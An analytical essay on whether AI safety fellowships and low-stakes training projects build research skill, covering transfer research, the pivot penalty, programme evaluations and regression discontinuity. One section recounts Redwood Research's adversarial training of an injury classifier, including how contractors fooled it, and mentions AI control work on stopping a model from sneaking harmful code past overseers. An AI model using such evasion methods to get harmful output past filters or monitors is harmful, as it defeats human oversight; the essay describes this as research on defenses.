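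A mentor has good reason to tell a trainee her project's odds of success, even though she may try less hard if she hears "one in ten". *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an introduction to Polanyi's thought, quotes his view that a researcher approaching a discovery is committed to "the conviction that there is something there to be discovered". But judging long odds, and working well in spite of them, is part of what she has come to learn. The mentor's estimate is also one of the few predictions that she could check against the outcome.

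**The mentor privately thinks the project is useless.** The by-product condition is fully met, because the trainee believes in the project and works hard for the result. The project can teach her execution, design and writing about as well as a useful one would, but it is the worst of the four for research taste. She will reasonably treat the mentor's approval as evidence that this kind of problem is worth twelve weeks, which the mentor doesn't believe. Whenever they later discuss the importance of the work, the mentor has to either keep pretending or tell her the truth.

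Concealing the project's educational purpose is also unfair to the trainee, since she is spending her own time on the project and might have chosen differently had she known. Elster's designer, who hides this purpose, gets her effort but misleads her about exactly what the slowest and scarcest feedback would have taught her.

How the mentor can handle the project depends on who proposed it. If it was the trainee's idea, he can tell her that he expects nobody to need the answer, explain why, and let her spend two weeks trying to change his mind. If it was his own idea, he can call it an exercise and keep it short. She will then probably care less about the result, but she can still care about getting it right.

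### The case for practice without results

A theory from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues suggests the opposite. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) attribute expert performance to years of deliberate practice, defined as activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance" (quoted in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a review by critics of the theory). From studies of violinists and pianists, Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that differences even among elite performers are closely related to how much of this practice they have done. Merely doing a job competently doesn't count, and Ericsson later argued that it may bring no further improvement.

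On this view, a research project is an inefficient way to learn research. A violinist who only gave concerts would play the hardest bar once an evening. Similarly, a fellow who only does projects may meet a misleading score like Lena's once in twelve weeks, and spend most of the remaining time on things she can already do. Her mentor could instead collect twenty old experiments with known flaws and give her half an hour to find the flaw in each. In ten hours she would get twenty rounds of practice in experimental design, with the answer straight after each, without anyone trying to produce a useful result.

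The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, pooled the available studies and found that differences in practice were associated with 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The amount of practice people need also varies greatly. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) found that chess players who had reached master level had practised for anywhere from a little over 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

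The last of those percentages, for professions such as research, is weaker evidence against drilling researchers than it seems, because the percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice improves any one of them. If everyone in a profession had practised for about the same time, practice would explain almost none of the differences between them, even if it had taught them everything they knew. The figures for games and music are also respectable when expressed as correlations, about 0.51 and 0.46, but a correlation can't rule out that more talented people simply practise more. So the evidence doesn't justify the claim that practice accounts for most of expertise, but it leaves open whether Lena would gain from her twenty flawed experiments.

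A more serious limit for research is that a drill needs someone who knows the answer. A drill based on an old experiment can meet this requirement because the experiment's flaw has since been found. But nobody knows which alignment problem deserves the next year of work. Nanda's prediction exercises come closest to deliberate practice in research taste, and they have to treat the mentor's opinion as the correct answer.

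Exercises work best where feedback is quick, so they are a direct alternative to any project that mainly improves execution. A tutorial with automatic tests uses almost none of a mentor's time, which is the largest cost in the illustrative formula. A funder who wants fellows to become faster and more careful programmers should compare a weak project with a month of exercises before comparing it with no training. The extra expense of a mentored project makes sense when the fellow makes real decisions about what to pursue and when to stop, and stays long enough to see how some of them turned out.

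## Whether skills from low-stakes projects carry over to important problems

The argument's second premise is that research skills gained from a project carry over to important problems, which usually differ from the project in several ways. Fellows mostly study small or public models for a few months, and their mistakes harm nobody. People who advise a company on whether to release its newest model must assess a larger system in less time, with no published answer to check their work against.

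### Near and far transfer

Psychologists use the word *transfer* for applying a skill learned on one task to another. They call it near transfer when the tasks are similar and far transfer when they are not. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published the founding experiments in 1901, when many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. They had people practise estimating the areas of small paper rectangles until they were much more accurate, then tested them on other shapes and larger sheets. People improved only about a third to a half as much on these. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

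A loss of that size would keep the illustrative project described earlier from breaking even, since that requires raising the trainee's later output by at least 0.057 research-years a year. If she gains 0.1 on work just like the project, 57% of that gain has to carry over to important work. Nobody has measured how much carries over for researchers, and estimating areas isn't much like research, but a funder who assumes 100% is certainly too optimistic.

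Psychologists disagreed about far transfer for a century, partly because they meant different things by "far". In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a taxonomy that divides the distance between two contexts into six parts. The examples here apply the taxonomy to Lena and her lie detector.

| Part of the context | Near to Lena's project | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another lie detector | A test for sabotage in computer code |
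| Physical setting | The same office | A company's secure site |
| Time | The following week | Five years later |
| Purpose | Another research project | Advice on whether to release a model |
| Social setting | Working with one mentor | Disagreeing with a team of thirty |
| Form | Code and graphs | A spoken argument in a meeting |

Her work on the audit team was similar in domain and form to her earlier project, so her success there was near transfer in those respects. The transfer was farther in time and purpose, because a year had passed and a decision now depended on the answer.

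Barnett and Ceci also ask whether a person is transferring a fixed procedure or a general principle, and whether it makes her faster, more accurate or better at choosing an approach. They also consider how much she has to remember without help, which matters a great deal in research. In experiments from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Only about three in ten of them solved the problem unprompted, but around three quarters did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

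Researchers don't get that hint. Gick and Holyoak also found that people transferred the idea more often after comparing two different stories that shared it. So a mentor could show Lena a second detector that failed for a similar reason and ask her what the two have in common. This would take an afternoon and may do more for transfer than another month on the first detector.

### Training for the mind in general

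Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have pooled studies of activities that people hoped would raise general ability. Their 2017 analysis of working-memory training for children found an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations on tasks similar to the training, but only 0.12 on more distant ones, such as reasoning and school subjects. Better-designed studies found smaller effects. Chess lessons seemed to improve mathematics and other skills by about a third of a standard deviation, but few of those studies compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined several such meta-analyses. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the effect on tasks unlike the training was close to zero.

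These findings count heavily against defending a weak project on the grounds that any rigorous work teaches people to think. They count much less against the claim that running experiments on language models makes someone better at running them. Most of the studies also covered weeks or months of exercises and measured the results with tests of intelligence or schoolwork, whereas a doctorate lasts for years and teaches methods that are meant to apply to more than one question.

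Some evidence from graduate training is encouraging. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett (1988) tested American graduate students from four fields on everyday problems. Over two years, students of psychology and medicine became much better at statistical and methodological reasoning, while students of law and chemistry hardly changed. The students had chosen their own fields, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits what the courses teach, because psychologists and doctors constantly draw conclusions from messy data about people. Far transfer seems possible when a course teaches a general principle and gives students many different cases to use it on, whereas a single fellowship project usually supplies only one.

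### The pivot penalty

Scientists who change subject provide evidence about professionals. Ryan Hill and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), analysed about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, along with well over a million US patents. For each paper, they counted how often its reference list cited each journal and compared these counts with those from the same author's papers over the previous three years. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is

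pivot = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The fraction is one minus the cosine similarity between the journals an author cited in the past and those she cites now. An author who cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one who cites none of them scores 1. An author who used to take 80% of her references from one journal and 20% from another, and now does the reverse, scores 0.53.

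Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for larger pivots appeared in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over five decades.

Selection could explain part of this pattern. Scientists may leave a subject because their work there is going badly, or publish an occasional paper elsewhere as a sideline. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, which removes lasting differences in talent but not the effects of a temporary slump, so they also looked at events that scientists hadn't chosen. Researchers who had been building on someone else's paper tended to move away from the area after it was retracted, and their impact fell. When the pandemic drew scientists into work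 on COVID-19, those from the most distant fields did worse than those already working nearby. These results make it hard to attribute the whole penalty to selection, although haste as well as inexperience may have hurt the scientists who rushed into virology in spring 2020.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier draft, praises the data but suggests other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Another problem is that citations depend partly on who already knows the author, so a newcomer's paper may attract fewer readers than an equally good paper by a specialist.

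Hill and colleagues show that researchers do worse in a new area than in a familiar one, but a funder of fellowships needs to know whether a trained newcomer does better than an untrained one. A fellow also has only a few months of specialised knowledge to lose by switching areas. Many moves within alignment would count as very small on this measure, since researchers who build lie detectors and researchers who audit models cite many of the same conferences.

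The penalty is more worrying for a doctoral student who spends five years on a convenient topic, expecting to switch to an important one afterwards. It also weakens the grantmaker's case for investing in adaptable researchers, since even good ones will probably do worse for a while after they switch.

### From practice tasks to important ones

A fellow who has worked only on small models already knows how to choose a comparison, hold other things constant and decide whether a difference is more than noise, and these skills apply to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Her knowledge of how models behave carries over less reliably. A small model may fail a test because it can't follow the question, while a frontier model may follow it and also detect signs that it is being tested. Experiments on frontier models also cost more, so she has to learn more from each one. Boyd Kane's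 team made part of this transition within a single project, moving from small models to a much larger one.

Many beginners write code alone in a notebook, where they can run short pieces of a program in any order. In a company's production codebase, a new employee has to read code that hundreds of others wrote, make changes that colleagues can review, and avoid breaking a training run that may cost more than her salary. Her habit of checking intermediate values before believing the final number will carry over, but she won't have had much practice at the rest. This gap is fairly easy to close, because feedback on code is quick and she can learn a lot in her first few months.

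Moving from a benchmark with a known answer to a question with no agreed measure of success is much harder. The benchmark's builder has already decided what counts as better. A researcher studying whether a model would sabotage its developers' work must first decide what evidence would settle the question, then defend that choice to people who disagree. Years of raising benchmark scores may not help much with this. Lena's project began with a benchmark, but the most valuable thing she learned came from no longer trusting it.

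Low stakes do not cause this last gap, since a toy problem can lack an agreed measure of success and engineers can tune an important product to a benchmark. A funder who cares about transfer should therefore give more weight to the decisions a project leaves to the trainee than to how important its subject sounds.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In August 2021, Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues at Redwood Research began trying to build a story-writing system that would never describe anybody getting hurt. Nobody needed such a system, but Redwood presented the task in its announcement that September as a small version of a future problem, in which a powerful model must never do some particular thing, such as deceive its creators, and checking whether it would is slow. Redwood hoped its techniques would be early steps towards those needed for that problem. It also gave reasons it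 called more mundane, including that the task suited a first public project with large language models.

In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Buck Shlegeris (2021) said he didn't expect the process to generalise to the problems Redwood really cared about. He still thought it a useful step, because more advanced techniques would share some of its practical difficulties. When someone asked him to imagine that Redwood had failed to be useful by 2027, he replied that some of its value came from building the capacity to do more good research later, including at other organisations that hired its staff away, so this capacity-building would also have to have failed.

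The system's language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system drew another sentence. The stories were fan fiction, and because Redwood had picked files in alphabetical order, most of them were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. According to an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022), the people labelling sentences needed eight pages of rules, which counted injuries to vampires but not to skeletons.

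Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe three rounds of attack on the classifier. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these descriptions. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. The researchers trained a new classifier on the results of each round.

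| Test | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's average time to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet readers judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. But Redwood had wanted a classifier that nobody could fool. After the paper came out, Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, spent about 40 minutes with the tool. He produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10% chance of injury.

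In a retrospective in September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that the project "had value as a learning experience" but had produced much less alignment progress than the team had hoped. The team regretted the positive tone of its first blog post about the results. It also didn't claim the failure as a useful negative result, because its own choices might explain it. It had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. It had also told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they produced borderline injuries instead of blatant ones.

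The team's third criticism was of the task itself. The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, so a larger model would have improved the results without teaching anyone much about alignment. The team now wanted tasks in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe.

The advice about contractors and retraining helps someone running a similar kind of data collection. The advice about choosing a task applies to almost any small experiment that stands in for a large problem, so it has the best chance of far transfer. This second piece of advice wasn't entirely new to the team. In the 2021 announcement, they had already worried about the difference between harm a model does by accident and harm it does knowingly, and had set aside failures that the story-writing model didn't understand either. A year later, the same worry had become a reason to change the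 task. The team may have needed to experience the consequences to see how much the distinction mattered, much as the Glasgow physicists had to watch their visitor at work, or a longer discussion at the start might have been enough.

The project did give its staff practice at questions with no agreed measure of success, such as which stories to judge quality on. Fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so even a poor filter could look good on them. Shlegeris also described facing a statistical puzzle nearly every day, such as how to recover a usable estimate of quality after the team had sampled stories with the wrong weights. Working with fictional injuries didn't make these measurement and statistical problems any easier.

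Redwood next turned to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which gave much faster feedback. One of its main focuses now is AI control, a research area it says it introduced, which studies safety measures meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them. Its first paper on control tests ways of stopping a model from getting harmful code past its overseers. This problem closely resembles the injury project, since both involve an adversary, a filter, limited human checking and a failure that must not happen even once. Other researchers and AI companies have built on the control work. The earlier practice may have helped, but this history doesn't establish that it did.

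But only Shlegeris is an author of both papers, out of twelve on the first and four on the second. If the skill carried over, it did so through him or through what colleagues passed on, not through most of the people who had practised it. An interest in worst-case failures could also have led Redwood to both projects without the first having improved the second. And nobody can say what the same team would have learned by starting with the simpler tasks in 2021. The retrospective is good evidence that the project changed what Redwood did next, since it openly reports the team's failure and names specific changes, but it doesn't show how much better the later research was as a result.

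Whether skills carry over from low-stakes projects matters a great deal to Redwood's case for itself. In response to critics of Redwood's cost, Thomas wrote that most of its expected value came from futures in which it produced more research value per dollar than it had in the past.

### Habits that hurt later work

Practice can also make people worse at a later task, which psychologists call negative transfer. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. After several problems with the same long solution, most of them kept using it on problems that needed only two jugs. Many then failed a problem on which the long method didn't work, although people without the practice solved it easily. Merim Bilalić and colleagues (2008) found a similar effect in experts. They gave strong chess players a position with a familiar winning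 sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first.

An alignment trainee's equivalent of the long solution may be a way of choosing problems. A twelve-week programme with a closing symposium favours questions that can be answered in twelve weeks, give a clear numerical result and make a publishable paper. A fellow who succeeds with such questions has good reason to choose similar ones again. She may then do badly in a job where the most useful question takes a year to answer, or where the result is a confidential memo explaining that a company's evidence is weaker than it looks.

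In FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on why scientists avoid risk, the biologist Carl Bergstrom says that junior scientists face incentives that conflict with norms of rigour. The article also describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues, which found that scientists using AI published over three times as many papers as others and advanced faster, while the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. More productive scientists may have adopted the tools sooner. Neither Bergstrom's remark nor the study shows that people keep habits formed under such incentives when they move to a job with different ones, and nobody seems to have followed alignment researchers for long enough to find out.

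Redwood's contractors are a small example of how people can learn the wrong skill from a poorly chosen target. They became skilled at lowering the classifier's score with borderline injuries. When Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier with the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently. A mentor can guard against the same problem by having a trainee rank her project ideas first by how publishable they are and then by who would act on the answer, and discussing with her the ideas whose rank changes. If she learns only the first ranking, the harm to her later choices could outweigh the technical skill she gained. In the illustrative formula, g would then be negative, and the project would do more harm to the field the longer she stayed in it.

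## Telling the effect of training from the effect of selection

Seventy-five percent of earlier MATS alumni now work in the field. This could reflect a training effect, which is the part of their later success that the programme caused, or a selection effect, which is the part that comes from whom it admitted.

The table below describes an invented programme with 100 alumni. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the programme and one without it, and only one happens.

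| Alumni | Number | In the field after the programme | In the field without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on their way in | 72 | Yes | Yes |
| Brought in by the programme | 8 | Yes | No |
| Put off by the programme | 2 | No | Yes |
| Never likely to stay | 18 | No | No |

Eighty of the alumni work in the field, so the programme can truthfully advertise 80%. But 74 of the same 100 people would have worked there anyway, which leaves a training effect of six percentage points. Suppose that 30% of rejected applicants also work in the field. Alumni are then 50 points ahead of them, and the gap divides as follows:

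80 − 30 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 30) = 6 + 44

The programme caused six points of the 50-point gap, and selection accounts for the other 44. Evaluators can count the 80% directly and the 30% in the comparison group with some effort, but they have to estimate the 74% because nobody can observe what participants would have done without the programme. People who credit the programme with the full 80% are in effect treating the 74% as zero.

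A count like this can also miss a benefit. If the programme made the first 72 people better at research, or got them into jobs a year sooner, they would still have a "yes" in both columns.

### What the programmes have published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, and had no stake in any of the programmes, audited the public evidence for 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published data on any comparison group. Those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two stated caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.

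Some of the most impressive figures came with the least explanation. LASR Labs, a London research programme, claimed that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it made this claim only in recruitment posts. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define those roles or say how many graduates it had counted. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

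Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, suggested a financial explanation for this contrast. The camp needed an assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had less reason to pay for one. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never shared the results. So more evidence exists than the audit could cover, but other donors and applicants can't check it.

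MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, then by the respondents' own estimates MATS was necessary for between 16% and 55% of the publications, depending on how many people gave each answer. The alumni who didn't reply may also have had less to report.

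Asking whether a particular paper would exist without the programme is a bigger problem, because hardly any would if their authors hadn't met there. Boyd Kane would probably not have written his paper on restricted training without MATS, but he might have written a different one or done something else of value. The training effect depends on everything he would otherwise have done, so asking about one paper can't measure it.

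The auditor was most struck by another result from MATS, that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment anyway. This inference seems weak, since someone may be willing to work unpaid because a good mentor is hard to find elsewhere. The result suggests that the stipend wasn't decisive for these fellows, but the mentoring could still have been.

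A later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. The accompanying analysis treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The employment figures also look unreliable. Of the 18 respondents in one cohort, 94% reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if nearly everyone fell into both categories.

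Arb estimated that 5–10% of AI Safety Camp's participants plausibly became researchers because of the camp. The estimate came from an outsider's judgment, not from the participants' own answers. Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone whose research picks up afterwards may not have needed it. The camp commissioned the work and lists two founders of Arb among its alumni. Arb gave the main job to an evaluator with no connection to the camp, and a figure as low as 5% doesn't suggest favouritism, but a sceptical funder would still want somebody else to repeat the evaluation.

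The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good reports its response rate, tries to extrapolate to the alumni who didn't respond, and gives a full cost per outcome. It also chose its outcome measures before sending out the survey, which stops an evaluator from picking whichever measure turns out best. It has no comparison group yet but says it will aim for one with its next cohort. Without one, even a careful survey can't show that 74 of the 80 alumni in the invented example would have been in the field anyway.

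A funder who adds up the achievements that different programmes claim can also count the same one twice, as with Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. In the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, a researcher at Apollo writes that the camp got him into the field, calls its counterfactual impact on him "probably high", and counts five other alumni among his colleagues. The camp also lists two founders of Apollo. Both accounts could be true, since an organisation can depend on two programmes at once.

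By January 2024, Chris Clay had assembled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. That month he publicly asked for someone to work out what proportion of these alumni would have entered AI safety without their fellowship, and he called the answer "The Golden Egg". Two years later, as far as the auditor could tell, nobody had taken up the request.

### Alumni who work on capabilities

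Some alumni go on to make AI systems more capable instead of safer. In a comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens cites data on MATS alumni in which 80% worked on AI safety and 10% on capabilities. He thought 10% was too high, but that an eight-to-one ratio probably made the programme worthwhile.

That ratio has the same flaw as any other placement figure, because it leaves out what would have happened without the programme. Suppose the invented programme, which added six people to the safety field, also moved three people into capabilities work who would otherwise have done neither. The ratio of its effects would then be two to one, even if eight of its alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. The ratio of effects could also be much better than eight to one, if everybody now working on capabilities was heading there anyway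 and the programme diverted a few others away from it.

People also disagree about which jobs count as safety. Dickens noted that 27% of the alumni were at AI companies and was nervous even about those doing safety work there, though he guessed that their work was good on balance. AI Safety Camp considers positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and has serious concerns about the other leading labs, although its list of what alumni went on to do includes one job at OpenAI. The same placement could therefore be a success in one evaluation and a failure in another, so evaluators should decide which jobs count before they look at anybody's career.

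### How well programmes rank applicants

The better mentors are at predicting who will become a good researcher, the larger the selection effect, and the less rejected applicants reveal about what fellows would have done without the programme. If mentors were only guessing, admission would be close to a lottery and comparing the two groups would be easy. The evidence suggests that mentors predict better than chance but not perfectly.

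An appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) describes a small test by an anonymous senior safety researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated them again after looking up what they had done since. On a ten-point scale, the later rating was 0.05 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

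The first impressions were about right on average but often wrong about individuals. An error of 1.37 is large, since most of the scores fell between 5 and 8. If the changes follow a bell curve and don't depend on the first score, someone first rated one point above a peer would end up below that peer about 30% of the time. The two people the researcher now rated highest had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

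The researcher didn't take these numbers too seriously, because the ratings of first impressions were guesses made years later. Knowing how people turned out probably makes remembered impressions look more accurate than they were. But some of the change may be real growth, which no first meeting could have revealed.

Fellowships have far more information about applicants than one conversation provides. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how much of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows could have been predicted from the fellows' applications. Each rating averages a fellow's scores for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission.

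| MATS cohort | Fellows analysed | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% |

The accompanying text gives the share as below 25% in every cohort, but that is true only of the first. The analysis, dated May 2026, is also unsigned. It uses MATS's internal application records and mentor evaluations and recommends changes to the autumn selection round, so someone with access to MATS's data evidently wrote it for MATS. Because nothing establishes who that was or whether MATS formally published the analysis, it should be treated as a working document.

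Two statistical problems bias these percentages in opposite directions. The models for the later two cohorts seem to have used about nine features each, and with so few fellows, some features will fit the ratings by luck. Nine random features would on average explain about 14% of the variance in ratings among 67 people and 17% among 55. The true predictive power is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

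Range restriction can hide how well applications predict mentor ratings. Only admitted fellows have these ratings, and most of them had strong applications, so there was little variation left to predict from. Similarly, if everyone in a class scored at least 90% on the entrance exam, their scores may be little help in predicting who will come top, but the exam could still have separated them from people who scored 40%.

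This may also explain a result that MATS treats as a paradox. In three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. A mentor who accepts someone with a low score has usually seen some other strength, and such fellows would weaken the relation between scores and performance even if coding mattered. The test might instead be a bad guide to research ability.

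Human judgment may predict mentor ratings better than counting achievements does. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence explained 16–18% of the variance in mentor ratings, while counts of résumé items explained only 5–6%. MATS cautions against using this result to draw conclusions about its newer scoring system, because the counts are a crude substitute for that system.

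Programmes can probably screen out people who are very unlikely to succeed, but they can't rank strong applicants accurately. MATS calls fine-grained ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". It also finds that fellows' performance depends a lot on things an application can't show, such as how well they get on with their mentor and project. An evaluator should therefore expect a large selection effect when comparing fellows with the average applicant, and a much smaller one when comparing the last few people a programme accepted with the first few it turned away.

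### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor proposed using this fact in a regression discontinuity analysis, a method economists have applied to research grants and start-up programmes.

1. Take the scores that applicants received before the programme decided whom to admit, and find the cutoff.
2. After a fixed time, find out what happened to the people on both sides. The auditor suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
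3. Plot the outcome against the score, and fit one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones.
4. Measure the vertical gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

In symbols, if *s* is the score, *c* the cutoff and *Y* the outcome, the estimated effect is

effect at *c* = lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *s*]

The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. Better applicants will do better even without the programme, so both lines slope upward. But ability shouldn't jump between someone who scored 69.9 and someone who scored 70.1, so a jump in career outcomes at that point must come from the programme.

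In the invented example, 80% of alumni and 30% of rejected applicants worked in the field. Suppose 55% of people just below the cutoff and 65% of people just above it did so. The training effect at the cutoff is then 10 points, far less than the 50 that a simple comparison would suggest. It is larger than the six-point effect for the whole cohort because nearly all of the strongest fellows in this example would have worked in the field without the training.

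A programme can do all this with old records, without changing whom it admits. Evaluators can trace most careers through public profiles and publications without relying on surveys. Programmes would still need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the records, since applicants supplied the information for a different purpose.

#### Small cohorts

MATS's summer 2026 cohort was one of the largest in the field, with 126 offers and, according to MATS, about 63 people on the waiting list. The waiting list is a promising comparison group because at least one mentor team had wanted each person on it. But comparing them with the 63 weakest admitted fellows would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 24 percentage points, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same reliability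 would take about 370 people on each side, or six cohorts of that size. A full regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it has to estimate the slope on each side of the cutoff as well as the jump.

Programmes such as LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 participants, are too small to do this alone. The auditor therefore suggested pooling data from several programmes, although this would lose most of the information about any one of them. A smaller study could still narrow the range of plausible effects, but a non-significant result wouldn't prove that the programme did nothing.

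#### Many mentors, many cutoffs

MATS doesn't have a single cutoff for admission. It describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows, so an applicant can meet some mentors' cutoffs and miss others'. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one such applicant, who interviewed with twelve mentors, received offers from five, and then took a different opportunity instead of becoming a fellow.

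Evaluators can account for people who decline offers by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If clearing the cutoff raises the chance of taking part by 80 points and the chance of working in the field by 8 points, the effect on people who took part because they cleared it is 8 ÷ 0.8, or 10 points. Evaluators could handle the many cutoffs by treating each mentor's ranked list as a small study and comparing the last person who got an offer with the next person on the list. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, mentors had ranked 147 of the 791 empirical applicants in the final stage, so most applicants were too far down to be near-misses.

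A harder problem is that mentors often know roughly where the cutoff will fall when they rank applicants. A mentor with four places and a hunch about one applicant can rank that applicant fourth. People just above the cutoff may then differ from people just below it in ways that no score records. An earlier numerical score from several independent reviewers would be safer, provided that it influenced admission and that the reviewers meant the same thing by it. One commenter on the audit, who had hired technical staff in industry, described a panel whose combined score had hidden its members' different ideas of a strong candidate.

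With more than 20 fellowships running, many applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects will join another one. Comparing them with accepted applicants then measures what MATS adds over an applicant's next best option. That is useful to MATS's funders, but it would greatly understate what fellowships add compared with having none at all.

#### Impact concentrated in a few people

An ML4Good organiser objected that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The organiser thought applicants near the cutoff rarely end up among those three. A method that studies only borderline applicants would therefore miss most of the people the programme is mainly run for.

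The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to borderline ones. Both claims are guesses about the same unknown quantity. Suppose a borderline fellow would achieve 0.2 research-years per year without the programme and 0.3 with it, while an outstanding fellow would go from 4 to 4.2. The borderline fellow improves by 50% and the outstanding one by only 5%, but the field gains twice as much from the outstanding one. If the outstanding fellow instead went from 4 to 4.05, the field would gain more from the borderline one. Regression discontinuity can't distinguish these cases, so although it can help a funder decide whether MATS should take 130 fellows instead of 120, it can't settle whether MATS should exist.

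A good result would also reflect the whole fellowship, not just the project. To isolate the project's effect, an evaluator would need to compare similar fellows in the same programme who did different projects. MATS's large joint stream might provide them, because its fellows choose among dozens of proposals. If too many fellows wanted the same project and a lottery decided who got it, any initial differences between the winners and losers would be due to chance. No programme appears to have tried this.

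Whether someone has a safety job after 18 months is evidence about who enters and stays in the field, which is *p* in the illustrative formula. It is poor evidence about *g*, how much better a researcher the person has become. Experts could assess *g* by reading later work without knowing who had been a fellow, but this would take many hours from the people with the least time to spare.

### Speed as an effect of training

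Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to bring in people who would otherwise stay out. It therefore takes the strongest applicants and gives them every resource it can. He argued that these people would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a leading safety organisation.

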